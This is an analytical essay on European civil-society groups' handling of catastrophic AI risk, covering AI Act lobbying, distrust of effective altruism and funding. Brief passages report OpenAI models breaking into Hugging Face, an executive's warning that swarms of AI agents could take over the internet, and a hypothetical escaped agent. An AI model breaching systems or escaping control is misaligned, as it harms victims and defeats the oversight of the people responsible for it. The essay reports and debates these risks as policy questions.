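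A better example for his argument came five months after his article. In her speech to Parliament in September 2026, von der Leyen warned about self-learning AI and praised the AI Act as an important step towards a safety net. She didn't mention that the EU had agreed in May to loosen the Act, or that the Commission had withdrawn its proposed AI liability law the year before, as Rudl (2026) points out in *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* ("Irresponsible AI panic"), a netzpolitik.org commentary. A politician can evidently sound worried about AI while weakening the rules for it, which is a good reason to distrust the politician but not evidence of a plan by the companies.

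Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they agreed on it at a secret meeting. This milder claim is plausible, but his headline calls existential risk the industry's "most successful strategy", and his examples do not establish that the strategy succeeded.

### Fersen's reply

Fersen wrote his October 2026 essay for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a circle of German Social Democrats, so he is not defending the industry. He argues that critics have confused the promise of superintelligence with warnings about it. Companies do use the promise to sell themselves, as Zuckerberg did in July 2025 by promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. But they spend money fighting the warnings. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign-finance network with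 $100 million for AI-friendly candidates from both American parties. If warnings raised share prices, Fersen writes, the industry would be promoting them.

Fersen then looks at who else calls the warnings marketing. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2023 that many of the people warning about AI were "paid to be doomers". In October 2025, after Anthropic supported a transparency law in California, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company of scaring people to capture its regulators. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for most new data centers, said in September 2026 that no new laws were needed. Fersen concludes that Germans who dismiss the warnings as advertising are unintentionally using the same language as people who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

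AlgorithmWatch's suspicion is not wrong just because Andreessen shares it. They draw opposite conclusions from it, since AlgorithmWatch wants strict enforcement of the AI Act and Andreessen wants as little regulation as possible. Fersen's comparison is still useful, because anyone who asks who benefits from the warnings should also ask who benefits from dismissing them, and investors in AI companies obviously do. Huang's position is also much closer to the cigarette executives' than Altman's is.

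Fersen's argument about money is weaker than it looks because it treats the industry as a single actor. Altman signed the extinction statement, while Brockman, at the same company, helped fund a campaign for candidates friendly to AI. A company might well want people to fear AI but not want a law against its risks, since fear makes its product sound powerful and the lack of a law lets the company sell it. The $100 million shows that some of the industry's richest people don't want politicians to act on the warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings are bad for business.

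### What the companies wanted from Brussels

If Kayser-Bril is right, the lobbying records should show companies using the danger of future AI to argue for weaker rules on present AI. Fersen's account implies that the records should instead show companies fighting the rules on their most capable models and playing down the danger.

OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the AI Act in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. TIME published the paper with *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-3 could be put to risky uses but argued, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (quoted in eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Google and Microsoft had already told officials that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk purpose, such as choosing which job applicants to interview,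 not on those that build general-purpose systems.

The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. It gave makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, and OpenAI had encouraged lawmakers to create that separate category, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*. Altman's public statements were also inconsistent. On 24 May 2023 he told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Six days later, the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement with his signature.

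Two rights organizations reviewed OpenAI's paper for TIME. Sarah Chander, then at EDRi, said that the company "got what they asked for", International Business Times reports. Daniel Leufer of Access Now thought OpenAI was basically asking lawmakers to trust it to regulate itself. Their suspicion was well founded, and it led them to criticize weak rules for general-purpose models, so they were not ignoring frontier AI. Chander also said that technology companies had hidden their financial interest behind arguments about AI's "utility and public benefit". This does not fit Kayser-Bril's account, since OpenAI was telling Brussels that its technology was useful and reasonably safe.

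Mistral, a French company that builds general-purpose models, presented itself as a European challenger to the American giants and made the same case. It wanted the law to cover uses of AI instead of the models, and was helped by Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was its adviser and shareholder. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Other governments and Parliament kept binding duties in the law. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which did not reduce campaigners' suspicions.

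| Company | Position on general-purpose models in the AI Act | Position on the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They should not count as high-risk in themselves | Signed it, then asked the EU for more "regulatory simplification" |
| Google | The strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes | Lobbied to make assessing discrimination optional, then signed |
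| Microsoft | The same as Google | The same as Google |
| Mistral | The law should regulate uses, not models | Signed it, but backed a two-year delay to the Act's duties for model makers |

Companies complained about the Code of Practice in much the same terms. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, and later refused to sign the final text. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the American government also wrote to the Commission to object. These arguments were about innovation and red tape, although the Code's compulsory list consisted mainly of catastrophic risks.

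Kayser-Bril's account does fit one episode, in which Google and Microsoft asked to make assessing discrimination optional. A company could reasonably prefer testing for a few extreme dangers, which it may expect never to find, to checking how its model treats people in thousands of different products. The lobbyists could benefit from fear of catastrophe without spreading it. The published documents are also only the ones that journalists and watchdogs obtained, and executives may have used other arguments in private meetings.

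Overall, the records fit Fersen's account better. They also show that people worried about catastrophe and people opposed to Big Tech sometimes wanted the same thing. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati (2025) complained that the Commission had given a few American companies privileged access as the drafting ended. Nemitz is a former Commission official and a long-standing critic of Big Tech's power. Oueslati worked for The Future Society, one of the AI governance think tanks that joined the rights organizations in signing the March 2025 letter on the Code.

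### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and democratic governments to agree on safety standards and then seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. He also promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reported that they would get offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and made the same promise, and Elon Musk wrote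 that "Dario is right".

Critics of Big Tech can find many reasons for suspicion. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the US government to stop selling the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Musk rents data-center capacity to Anthropic. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that Chinese critics called the plan a "Cold War tactic".

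Someone who takes the warnings seriously can point out that Heck also asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models, including Anthropic's, and let the government block unsafe ones. Companies that only want publicity do not usually ask for a regulator that could stop them from selling their main product. The offer to let outsiders watch them work also does not fit the theory that they want everyone to trust them.

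By early December the requests had become more urgent. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal came from Altman and Brockman. Brockman had previously helped to fund Leading the Future.

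A company risks very little by asking for a law until somebody tries to pass one. Europe already has such a law in the AI Act. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (January 2026) boasted that OpenAI was the first American developer to sign the Code of Practice, but also called "regulatory simplification" essential. If the companies mean what they said in the autumn, their lobbyists in Brussels should stop asking for lighter rules on frontier models. Rights organizations know how to monitor lobbying, and they would learn more about the companies' sincerity from it than from another essay by Amodei.

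### Useful, invented or false?

Calling the warnings marketing can mean that they are useful to companies, that companies invented them, or that they are false. Each claim needs different evidence, but critics often move from one to another without noticing.

Kayser-Bril and Doctorow are right that the warnings can help AI companies. The warnings make a product sound powerful, give executives access to prime ministers, and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

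The companies did not invent the warnings. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Adami (2026), in *Sogenannte „künstliche Intelligenz“: Weltuntergang mit Werbewirkung* ("So-called 'artificial intelligence': the end of the world as advertising"), in the Luxembourg weekly woxx, treats the latest doom scenarios as both an advertising campaign and an expression of the companies' ideology. For Altman and Amodei, that is more convincing than calling the scenarios only advertising, but it weakens the charge that they made the danger up, because people believe their own ideology.

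Whether the warnings are true depends mainly on what AI systems can do. If a chemical company told its neighbors that its plant might explode and that only the company could be trusted to run it, they should doubt the second claim but not ignore the first. A company's self-interest matters most when its word is the only evidence, as with Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months, and much less in a case like the Hugging Face breach, which the victim reported first.

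Some left-wing critics of the industry also think the marketing charge explains too little. The essay *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* accepts that there is plenty of hype but calls it "dangerously inadequate" to treat AI mainly as a con and talk of doom as advertising. It points to people already losing work and rights because of AI. Critics who keep insisting that the technology is overrated may be badly prepared when it turns out to work.

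### Did the suspicion cause the silence?

Suspicion that the warnings were marketing cannot explain why the 2021 coalition left out catastrophic risk, because the companies had not yet begun warning the public. By 2023 the suspicion was sincere, rather than an excuse the groups thought of years later. The British summit letter of October 2023 complained that the companies building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules.

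The groups mostly did not listen when independent scientists gave the same warning, which suggests that distrust of companies was not the main cause. netzpolitik.org attributed the pause letter to "numerous AI experts" but still called it "bullshit" in several respects. Kayser-Bril discusses the extinction statement without mentioning Hinton or the hundreds of other signatories who did not run an AI company.

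A campaigner in Berlin could understandably have thought that the scientists and the executives belonged to the same world. Hinton had worked for Google for ten years, and technology companies pay for a lot of academic research on AI, including some critical research, as UMBAU complains. But a group that distrusted Altman could have quoted Yoshua Bengio against him. Bengio signed both the letter and the statement, had spent his career at a university in Montreal, and wanted much stricter regulation.

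The reactions to the 2026 warnings show how long the habit has lasted. AlgorithmWatch co-founder Spielkamp (2026) responded to Amodei and Altman within two days in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* ("Artificial intelligence is not a natural event"), a commentary on netzpolitik.org. Its introduction says that the real loss of control will come if the media and politicians repeat the warnings. On the same day, Schmollack (2026) told readers of the left-wing newspaper taz in *Panikmache der KI-Firmen* ("The AI companies' scaremongering") that the panic was probably more a marketing strategy than a real danger.

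Two weeks later, Rudl argued differently on netzpolitik.org, writing that people should start to take the company heads "seriously, but not at their word". He left open whether an apocalypse was close, and argued that the companies should take responsibility for the harm they cause instead of leaving the public to pay for it. This position keeps all of the old suspicion of Big Tech and gives a rights organization something to ask for, such as a liability law that could make OpenAI pay the victims of an escaped agent as well as those of a biased one.

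Distrust of the companies probably helped move groups from silence to open objection in 2023, because it gave those that already had other priorities a good reason not to reconsider them. By April 2026 it was more a justification for the silence than a cause of it. The AI Act's duties for frontier models had applied for eight months, so a group that thought the companies were exploiting fear could have demanded that the AI Office check their safety claims. The same distrust had led Corporate Europe Observatory to demand tighter rules long before then.

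## Did distrust of effective altruism keep them away?

Several leading European rights organizations distrust effective altruism, and they or their funders have said so in writing since 2023. But some of these groups have signed letters alongside organizations close to the movement, and the first big coalition statement to leave out catastrophic risk came before the dispute. Distrust probably made some groups less willing to listen, but it can't have been the main reason they stayed away from the subject.

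### Who speaks for civil society?

The clearest early complaint comes from the European AI & Society Fund's 2023 review of grants in the field, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* The Fund pools money from 14 foundations and was then supporting 30 organizations. It objected to the role of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had just organized the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. FLI presented itself as a civil-society organization and took part in many of the same policy forums as the Fund's grantees. The Fund predicted that many policymakers would therefore take FLI's position for the "civil society view" and overlook groups that speak for fundamental rights, social justice and the people AI affects.

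The Fund added that the letter's signatories were mostly people whose views already reached policymakers through industry or influential academics. The Future of Life Institute's own figures support this. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) lists more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories.

The Fund also wrote that Elon Musk's foundation "largely" funded FLI, but this was out of date. Musk paid for FLI's first grant program for AI safety research, soon after it was founded in 2014. But FLI's *Finances* names Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as the largest donor "by far". In 2021 he gave the institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million on paper, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. In 2023, the year of the complaint, FLI took in only $624,714 and covered most of its remaining costs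 from Buterin's gift. The next year it raised $85,000 and spent about $17 million, according to an earlier version of *Finances*.

The mistake was common. Press reports about the pause letter, citing the EU's lobbying register, had also named Musk's foundation as FLI's main funder. NEWS.am, retelling a Politico article from November 2022, called Musk FLI's most prominent patron.

The Fund's wider worry was that new technology fortunes were entering philanthropy with more direction from the founder and fewer checks than older foundations have, and replacing Musk with Buterin does not answer it. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has donated to FLI and is one of the five directors who oversee its policy positions. While the AI Act was still a proposal, FLI wrote on its website about the law that it worked "closely with leading AI developers" to prepare those positions. However, it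 refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build AGI, including Musk's.

Buterin does not seem to control the institute, because a donor who did would not have needed to complain about it in public. He publicly distanced himself from it on 13 March 2026, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that he did so because FLI had moved from a wide agenda on existential risk to cultural and political advocacy about AI, and because it had cashed in around $500 million of his tokens when he expected $25 million at most.

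The money has since become harder to follow. FLI received about €38.5 million in donations in 2025, nearly all of it from the Lightcone Foundation, according to the lobbying register of the Bundestag (2026). Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* records that FLI itself set up that foundation the same year with a grant of $162.6 million. Most of the donation was presumably FLI's own endowment coming back, but a German official who looked up the donor would learn very little from its name.

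There is little evidence on whether policymakers confused FLI with everyone else. NEWS.am credits FLI, which had three people in Brussels at the time, with influencing some of the most controversial parts of the AI Act, and says Google and Microsoft lost arguments to it. But Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, evidently knew whom he was dealing with. He told Politico that FLI's people were "rather pragmatic" and "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". In early July 2023, soon after the Fund's complaint, *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’* (Vanham, 2023) reported an MEP's view that the law was about technology's role in everyday life, so at least this MEP had not taken FLI's priorities to be the public's.

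The Fund also had an interest here, because it was trying to persuade foundations to give more to its own field, and pointing to a rich rival with a famous patron was a good way to make that case.

### Officials with links to the movement

AlgorithmWatch took up the subject in 2025, when Loi and colleagues warned of a "general encroachment" of effective altruist ideas, staff and money into politics and philanthropy. Their main example is from the United States, where Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in the movement, ran a fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues compare this to a foundation placing an adviser with an MEP who goes on to chair the committee writing the EU's AI law.

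Through the fellowship, a funder with a strong view about AI did gain access to an important office. But Loi and colleagues do not show that Katz changed any policy, and the European half of their comparison is hypothetical. They also cite the Fund's 2023 review as evidence of the encroachment. The review's main European example is FLI, so two of the field's best-known complaints rest partly on the same organization.

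Bertuzzi (March 2026) reported in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, an article for the news service MLex, that many officials in the safety unit of the EU's AI Office have links to effective altruism. He wrote that the growing influence of the movement's focus on catastrophe could affect how the EU regulates AI companies, and he contrasted this focus with a tradition of AI ethics centered on human rights.

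"Links" can mean anything from a previous job at an institute the movement funds to a university reading group. The unit employs more than 40 of the AI Office's 140 or so staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Some overlap is to be expected, because people who fear an AI catastrophe apply for jobs preventing one, much as people who care about privacy apply to data-protection authorities. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, which belongs to the movement, recommends the AI Office to its readers in *European Union, AI Office*.

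Rights groups still have a fair concern. The unit enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and those rules cover discrimination as well as weapons. An official who has spent five years thinking about pandemics may not ask a company much about how its model treats Roma job applicants. But that would be a reason for them to press the unit harder. An article from March 2026 is also weak evidence of why rights groups stayed away in 2023.

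### Philosophy, donors or seats?

The complaints mix objections to a philosophy, to rich donors and to a competitor. A group could hold any one of these objections without the others.

The harshest objection is philosophical. In *An odd and peculiar ideology*, a 2023 interview with netzpolitik.org, the philosopher Émile Torres, who used to write for FLI, said that longtermism has two main dangers. The first is that present suffering looks trivial next to a universe full of future people. Torres quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had described catastrophes such as the Second World War as "mere ripples on the great sea of life". The second danger is that someone who believes utopia is within reach may feel justified in killing whoever stands in the way.

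Torres has a point about the first danger, and AlgorithmWatch made a similar case more soberly. The second is a warning about what a fanatic might do, and most moral theories have had fanatics. A commentary by the Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) also called longtermism "a flawed philosophy". But a campaigner who agrees with all of this can still want to protect people who are alive now from an AI catastrophe.

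An objection to donors is about power. By the time of the Fund's complaint, critics could cite a notorious example in Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022 amid fraud. The obvious response is to refuse such money and demand disclosure. A group can do both and still work on frontier AI if it can find other funding.

The rivalry over seats is the most practical complaint, and both sides do want access to the same institutions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS 2026) announced in June that its researcher Mantas Mazeika had joined the AI Act's 60-member scientific panel. The Act's Advisory Forum, through which civil society is supposed to advise the Commission, was late, and academics and campaigners protested in April 2026 in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The Commission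 was responsible for setting up the forum, so effective altruists are not to blame for the delay.

Rivalry is also a strange reason for silence. An organization that fears losing its seat to a competitor normally makes sure to attend.

### Is it because the movement is American?

Much of effective altruism's history lies outside the United States, so European groups would be mistaken if they distrusted it for being American. Torres traces the movement's roots to a 1972 article by Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher. Its first organization, Giving What We Can, started in Oxford in 2009. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary, a fierce critic of the movement, calls it an "Oxford-based enterprise" and says that many early longtermists belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the Swedish-born Bostrom founded. According to Fortune (2020), Tallinn,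 who is Estonian, co-founded both FLI and a center on existential risk at the University of Cambridge.

Much of the money is American. Musk gave to the Oxford institute, and Open Philanthropy gave $1.9 million to FLI, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*.

But American money also supports the rights organizations. In the Fund's 2023 survey, its grantees relied heavily, especially for running costs, on Luminate, Germany's Bosch foundation and the Open Society Foundations, which the American investor George Soros founded. Luminate was built on the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, so the field accepts some technology wealth too. The Fund noted that American foundations had supported civil-society work on AI longer and more generously than European ones. In 2021 it had advised European funders to look at how Americans were paying for work against bias.

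The critics also have ties on both sides of the Atlantic. Torres, an American, was doing a doctorate in Hannover at the time of the interview. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works in the United States, later popularized the acronym "TESCREAL", which ties effective altruism and longtermism to five other futurist movements. AlgorithmWatch relies on the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor when it disputes estimates of existential risk. Europe has its own critics, such as Gleiberman, whose paper *Effective Altruism*, in the University of Antwerp's repository, calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to move beyond human biology.

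The groups don't mind American allies either. The Washington-based Open Markets Institute signed the letter on the Digital Omnibus that EDRi published. In April 2026, EPIC's *U.S. civil society groups call on the EU to protect digital regulations* (2026) urged the EU to "hold firm" against American pressure on its digital laws.

The claim holds up only as distrust of Silicon Valley, where the same few people have funded both AI companies and warnings about them. Tallinn and Musk were both early backers of OpenAI. This is a reasonable worry, but it has little to do with nationality, since Tallinn is Estonian. Loi and colleagues go further, writing that effective altruism and longtermism fit well with the current American administration's political activity. This is hard to reconcile with that administration's objections to the Code of Practice and its AI adviser's attack on Anthropic.

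### What people on the other side reply

Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who has himself used longtermist arguments, offers a reply in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He expected to find both camps telling each other to be quiet, but concluded that such demands came "overwhelmingly" from people who work on AI ethics. In his experience, people who worry about catastrophe almost never object to work on bias, though they do object to being told that their own subject is harmful.

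He accepted that the complaint would be fair if talk of catastrophe deprived other work of attention and resources. He pointed to two preliminary studies, neither of which he called conclusive. One tracked attention and resources for AI ethics through 2023 and found a substantial increase after the two open letters. The other, an experiment, found that people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on present problems.

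In 2023, prime ministers were listening to the people warning about extinction. I suspect this also helps explain the asymmetry, because people who are being heard rarely ask others to stop talking.

Häggström's psychological explanations are weaker, and he labels them speculative. He suggests that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody equally. That may be true of some people, but most catastrophes harm some groups more than others. An engineered pandemic, for example, would probably kill more people in crowded refugee housing than in villas.

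His advice to his own side is more useful. He suggests it stop appealing to future generations in public, because this is a roundabout way to say that AI might kill people alive now, and it may make the danger sound less urgent. He wants both camps to unite against accelerationists, who think AI should advance as fast as possible. He concedes that Torres has some grounds for suspicion, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and kept racing to develop AI.

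In March 2023, FLI responded to the charge that it neglected present harms. It said that addressing these and addressing catastrophic risks were "not mutually exclusive" and listed measures it had supported, including the AI Act and the proposed liability law for AI. Nadia Benaissa of Bits of Freedom later asked why people who fear extinction are less shocked by the deaths that AI weapons already cause. At least one organization in that camp, FLI, had been campaigning for years for limits on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, ten days after Benaissa's question, it cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and others, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty talks on such weapons.

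### Who worked with whom in Brussels

The statements the two camps signed together are the best evidence on whether distrust kept them apart. FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 and joined the big coalition statement that November. In late 2023 it signed a letter to the AI Act's negotiators, published in Avaaz's *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*. The signatories wanted private companies as well as public bodies to assess high-risk systems for their effects on fundamental rights. They also rejected voluntary codes as a substitute for binding rules on general-purpose models, and did not mention extinction.

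| Joint letter | Some rights organizations that signed | Signatories concerned with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act statement, November 2021 | EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, Amnesty International | Future of Life Institute |
| Letter to AI Act negotiators, late 2023 | Civil Liberties Union for Europe | Future of Life Institute |
| Code of Practice letter, March 2025 | ARTICLE 19, ECNL, CDT | The Future Society, Pour Demain |
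| Digital Omnibus letter, November 2025 | EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, Amnesty International | None of these three |
| AI Act letter, April 2026 | EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, Amnesty International | None of these three |

ECNL is the most revealing case. In August 2024 it warned about organizations with longtermist views. Seven months later it signed a letter with The Future Society, which had received €365,000 from FLI in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. ECNL cooperated despite its distrust because the two organizations wanted the same change to the Code.

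In the first three letters in the table, the groups worried about catastrophe joined demands about rights and binding rules, but the rights organizations did not sign any demand specifically about catastrophe. By the time of the Omnibus, the two camps were no longer signing together. FLI and The Future Society are missing from both later letters, including the one in Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*. They may have declined, or the organizers may not have asked them.

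There is little sign that effective altruist groups shut rights organizations out. The best-documented complaint about access to the Code of Practice comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which investigated and blamed Big Tech's privileges. Rights groups lost ground in the Code, but partly because of lobbying by Google and Microsoft.

### When the warning came from Bengio or Hinton

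If distrust of effective altruism were the deciding factor, rights organizations should have been friendlier to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who made their names in computer science long before the movement existed. Häggström reports a surge of complaints after both the pause letter, which Bengio signed, and the extinction statement, which Hinton signed. His examples are mostly academics and journalists, so they are only indirect evidence about European rights organizations.

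Neither letter clearly tests whether distrust of effective altruism kept these organizations away, though. FLI organized the first and consulted Bengio on the text, and the Center for AI Safety compiled the second. A campaigner who distrusted the organizers could have discounted the scientists too.

Bengio's later work on the *International AI Safety Report* and the Code of Practice is a better test because governments and the Commission backed it. ARTICLE 19 and CDT took part in drafting the Code, so they could evidently work with an official version of the warning. But although the groups became more willing to join the discussion with the effective altruism movement largely uninvolved, they still asked for what they had always wanted, not for more on weapons or loss of control.

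## Did they lack the money and staff?

European rights organizations are short of staff, and most of their foundation funders are mainly interested in democracy, human rights and social justice. This helps explain why few groups started their own work on catastrophic AI risk, but not why groups with the same funder behaved differently or why several spent time arguing against the subject.

### How a foundation's priorities reach a campaign

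A foundation can shape what a campaign group works on through the themes it funds, rarely having to tell the group what to think. Suppose the trustees of a German foundation choose "democracy" as a program theme, and a program manager writes a call for proposals on algorithms and elections. A group in Berlin has one policy officer to spare, who could study either chatbots' answers to voters or how companies test their models for loss of control. The group applies to do the chatbot study because only that clearly fits the call. The grant agreement lists what she will publish, and two years later the program manager checks the list before deciding whether to renew. The group is still free to work on loss of control, but it has no funding to do so.

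A core grant covers salaries, rent and other running costs, so it leaves a group much freer than a project grant, which pays for agreed work. Bits of Freedom's *Supporters & finances* warns that project money makes it harder to be a good employer and to keep expertise. In its 2023 review of the field, the European AI & Society Fund reported that its grantees wanted multi-year core funding above all, and that without it some were offering staff "borderline precarious" contracts. Few people would spend years learning to evaluate frontier models on a contract that might end after a year.

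Grant renewal also encourages groups to stay close to what they already do. The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* describes its latest round, in which it considered proposals from 24 grantees, renewed 14 for two years and stopped supporting ten. Eight of the 14 can receive unrestricted money. The Fund describes the plans of 13 groups, which include enforcing the AI Act, investigating welfare algorithms and campaigning against data centers. None of the descriptions mentions weapons or loss of control. EDRi, which gets €120,000, does plan "a more comprehensive critique of generative AI", so the grant leaves it some room to work on the most capable models.

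Some rights organizations receive funders' money through another organization. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the Open Society Justice Initiative paid for work on secure communications. EDRi passed the money on to members in Greece, the Czech Republic, Germany and Austria, who used it to oppose laws allowing spyware. The money reflected the funder's interest, but it also supported EDRi's own choice, since the network was already campaigning against spyware.

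Rights organizations can get money for lawsuits from the Digital Freedom Fund. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the fund supported 11 projects in its first application round of the year and held a retreat in Munich on AI litigation. But this money is of little use for work on catastrophic AI risk, because nobody can yet sue over it.

### What the foundations were willing to pay for

The Fund's grantees named 41 philanthropic funders in 2023. Few of them had a program on AI, and most approached it through democracy, human rights or social justice. Two-thirds of the grantees also received money from at least one of the Fund's partner foundations. The grantees relied so heavily on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate for core funding that a change of strategy at any of the three could have hurt many groups at once.

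These figures are a rough guide. The grantees volunteered them in February 2023 without a common format, and the Fund noted that groups feared losing grants if they talked about their finances. The survey covered only organizations that the Fund supported. The Fund also had a reason to stress how little money there was, because it was raising funds itself.

According to the review, a foundation usually takes up a new subject only if it has a "champion", such as a program manager with a background in computer science who persuades colleagues that AI affects their existing work. At one foundation, a trustee became interested in AI and directed some money to two conferences, but the staff lacked the expertise to go further and saw the field as "too complicated". A rights group that wanted to work on AI and biological weapons would probably have needed its own champion inside a foundation.

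Some foundations worried that paying for work on AI would take money from their existing priorities. The Fund wanted to overcome this "zero-sum" view and argued that a foundation concerned with democracy or migration could include AI in the work it already did. People worried about catastrophe answer the distraction argument in much the same way. By that reasoning, a digital-rights funder can probably add frontier risk without abandoning victims of surveillance.

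The European AI & Society Fund has since grown from 14 funding partners to 18. According to its announcement *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, which appears to date from 2026, the Fund had raised €10 million in 18 months and had awarded €13.6 million since 2020.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, works on a different scale. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports the organization's commitments to AI safety, security and training new people for the field.

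| Funder | Amount | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI & Society Fund | €13.6 million | 2020 to about early 2026 | All grants awarded |
| European AI & Society Fund | €10 million | 18 months to about early 2026 | Money raised from partners |
| European AI & Society Fund | €1.8 million | Two years, probably 2026 and 2027 | Renewed grants to 14 groups |
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | 2024 | Commitments to AI safety |
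| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | Commitments to AI safety |
| Coefficient Giving | More than $1 billion | 2026, forecast | Commitments to AI safety |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, more than twenty times everything the Fund had awarded since 2020. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two fields, because the Fund is one of many funders of rights groups and Coefficient Giving pays for expensive technical research around the world, including a $160 million grant to one new research organization. But even Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, several times what EDRi can expect to raise in that time.

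Money was available for work on frontier risk, though not from the usual funders of European rights groups. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* focuses on misuse, accidents and loss of control, and lists policy work among the things it supports. A rights group might still have had good reasons not to apply, such as distrust of the funder's roots in effective altruism or doubt that it would pay for a European human-rights lawyer.

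Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Future of Life Institute is among the 16 foundation donors that EDRi lists for 2025 or the seven funds that Bits of Freedom names on its website. Such lists leave out offers that a group turned down and applications that failed, and groups seldom publish either. A refused offer would suggest that the group objected to the donor or the subject, while a failed application would suggest that it wanted to do the work but could not pay for it.

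### Did the money change what groups did?

Foundations may choose groups that already share their priorities, or groups may change their priorities to get grants. In either case, funders and grantees would agree on priorities.

The order of events favors the idea that funders chose like-minded groups. Bits of Freedom was founded in 1999, EDRi in the early 2000s and AlgorithmWatch in 2017. The Fund began in 2020, so it cannot have set their original agendas. Older foundations could have, however, and a group's interest in surveillance in 2015 is weak evidence of what it would have thought about loss of control.

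The Fund, then called the European AI Fund, also asked people in the field what they wanted. For its 2021 study *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?*, researchers interviewed academics and members of civil society, who most often gave priority to investigations and strategic litigation. The study described state surveillance, profiling by companies and monopoly power as already central to digital-rights work. It recommended funding stories about AI's effects on people, research to check claims about the technology, and scrutiny of how governments use it. The Fund seems to have adopted the field's agenda more than it invented one. But a funder that mainly interviews people already in a field is unlikely to hear about subjects the field has missed.

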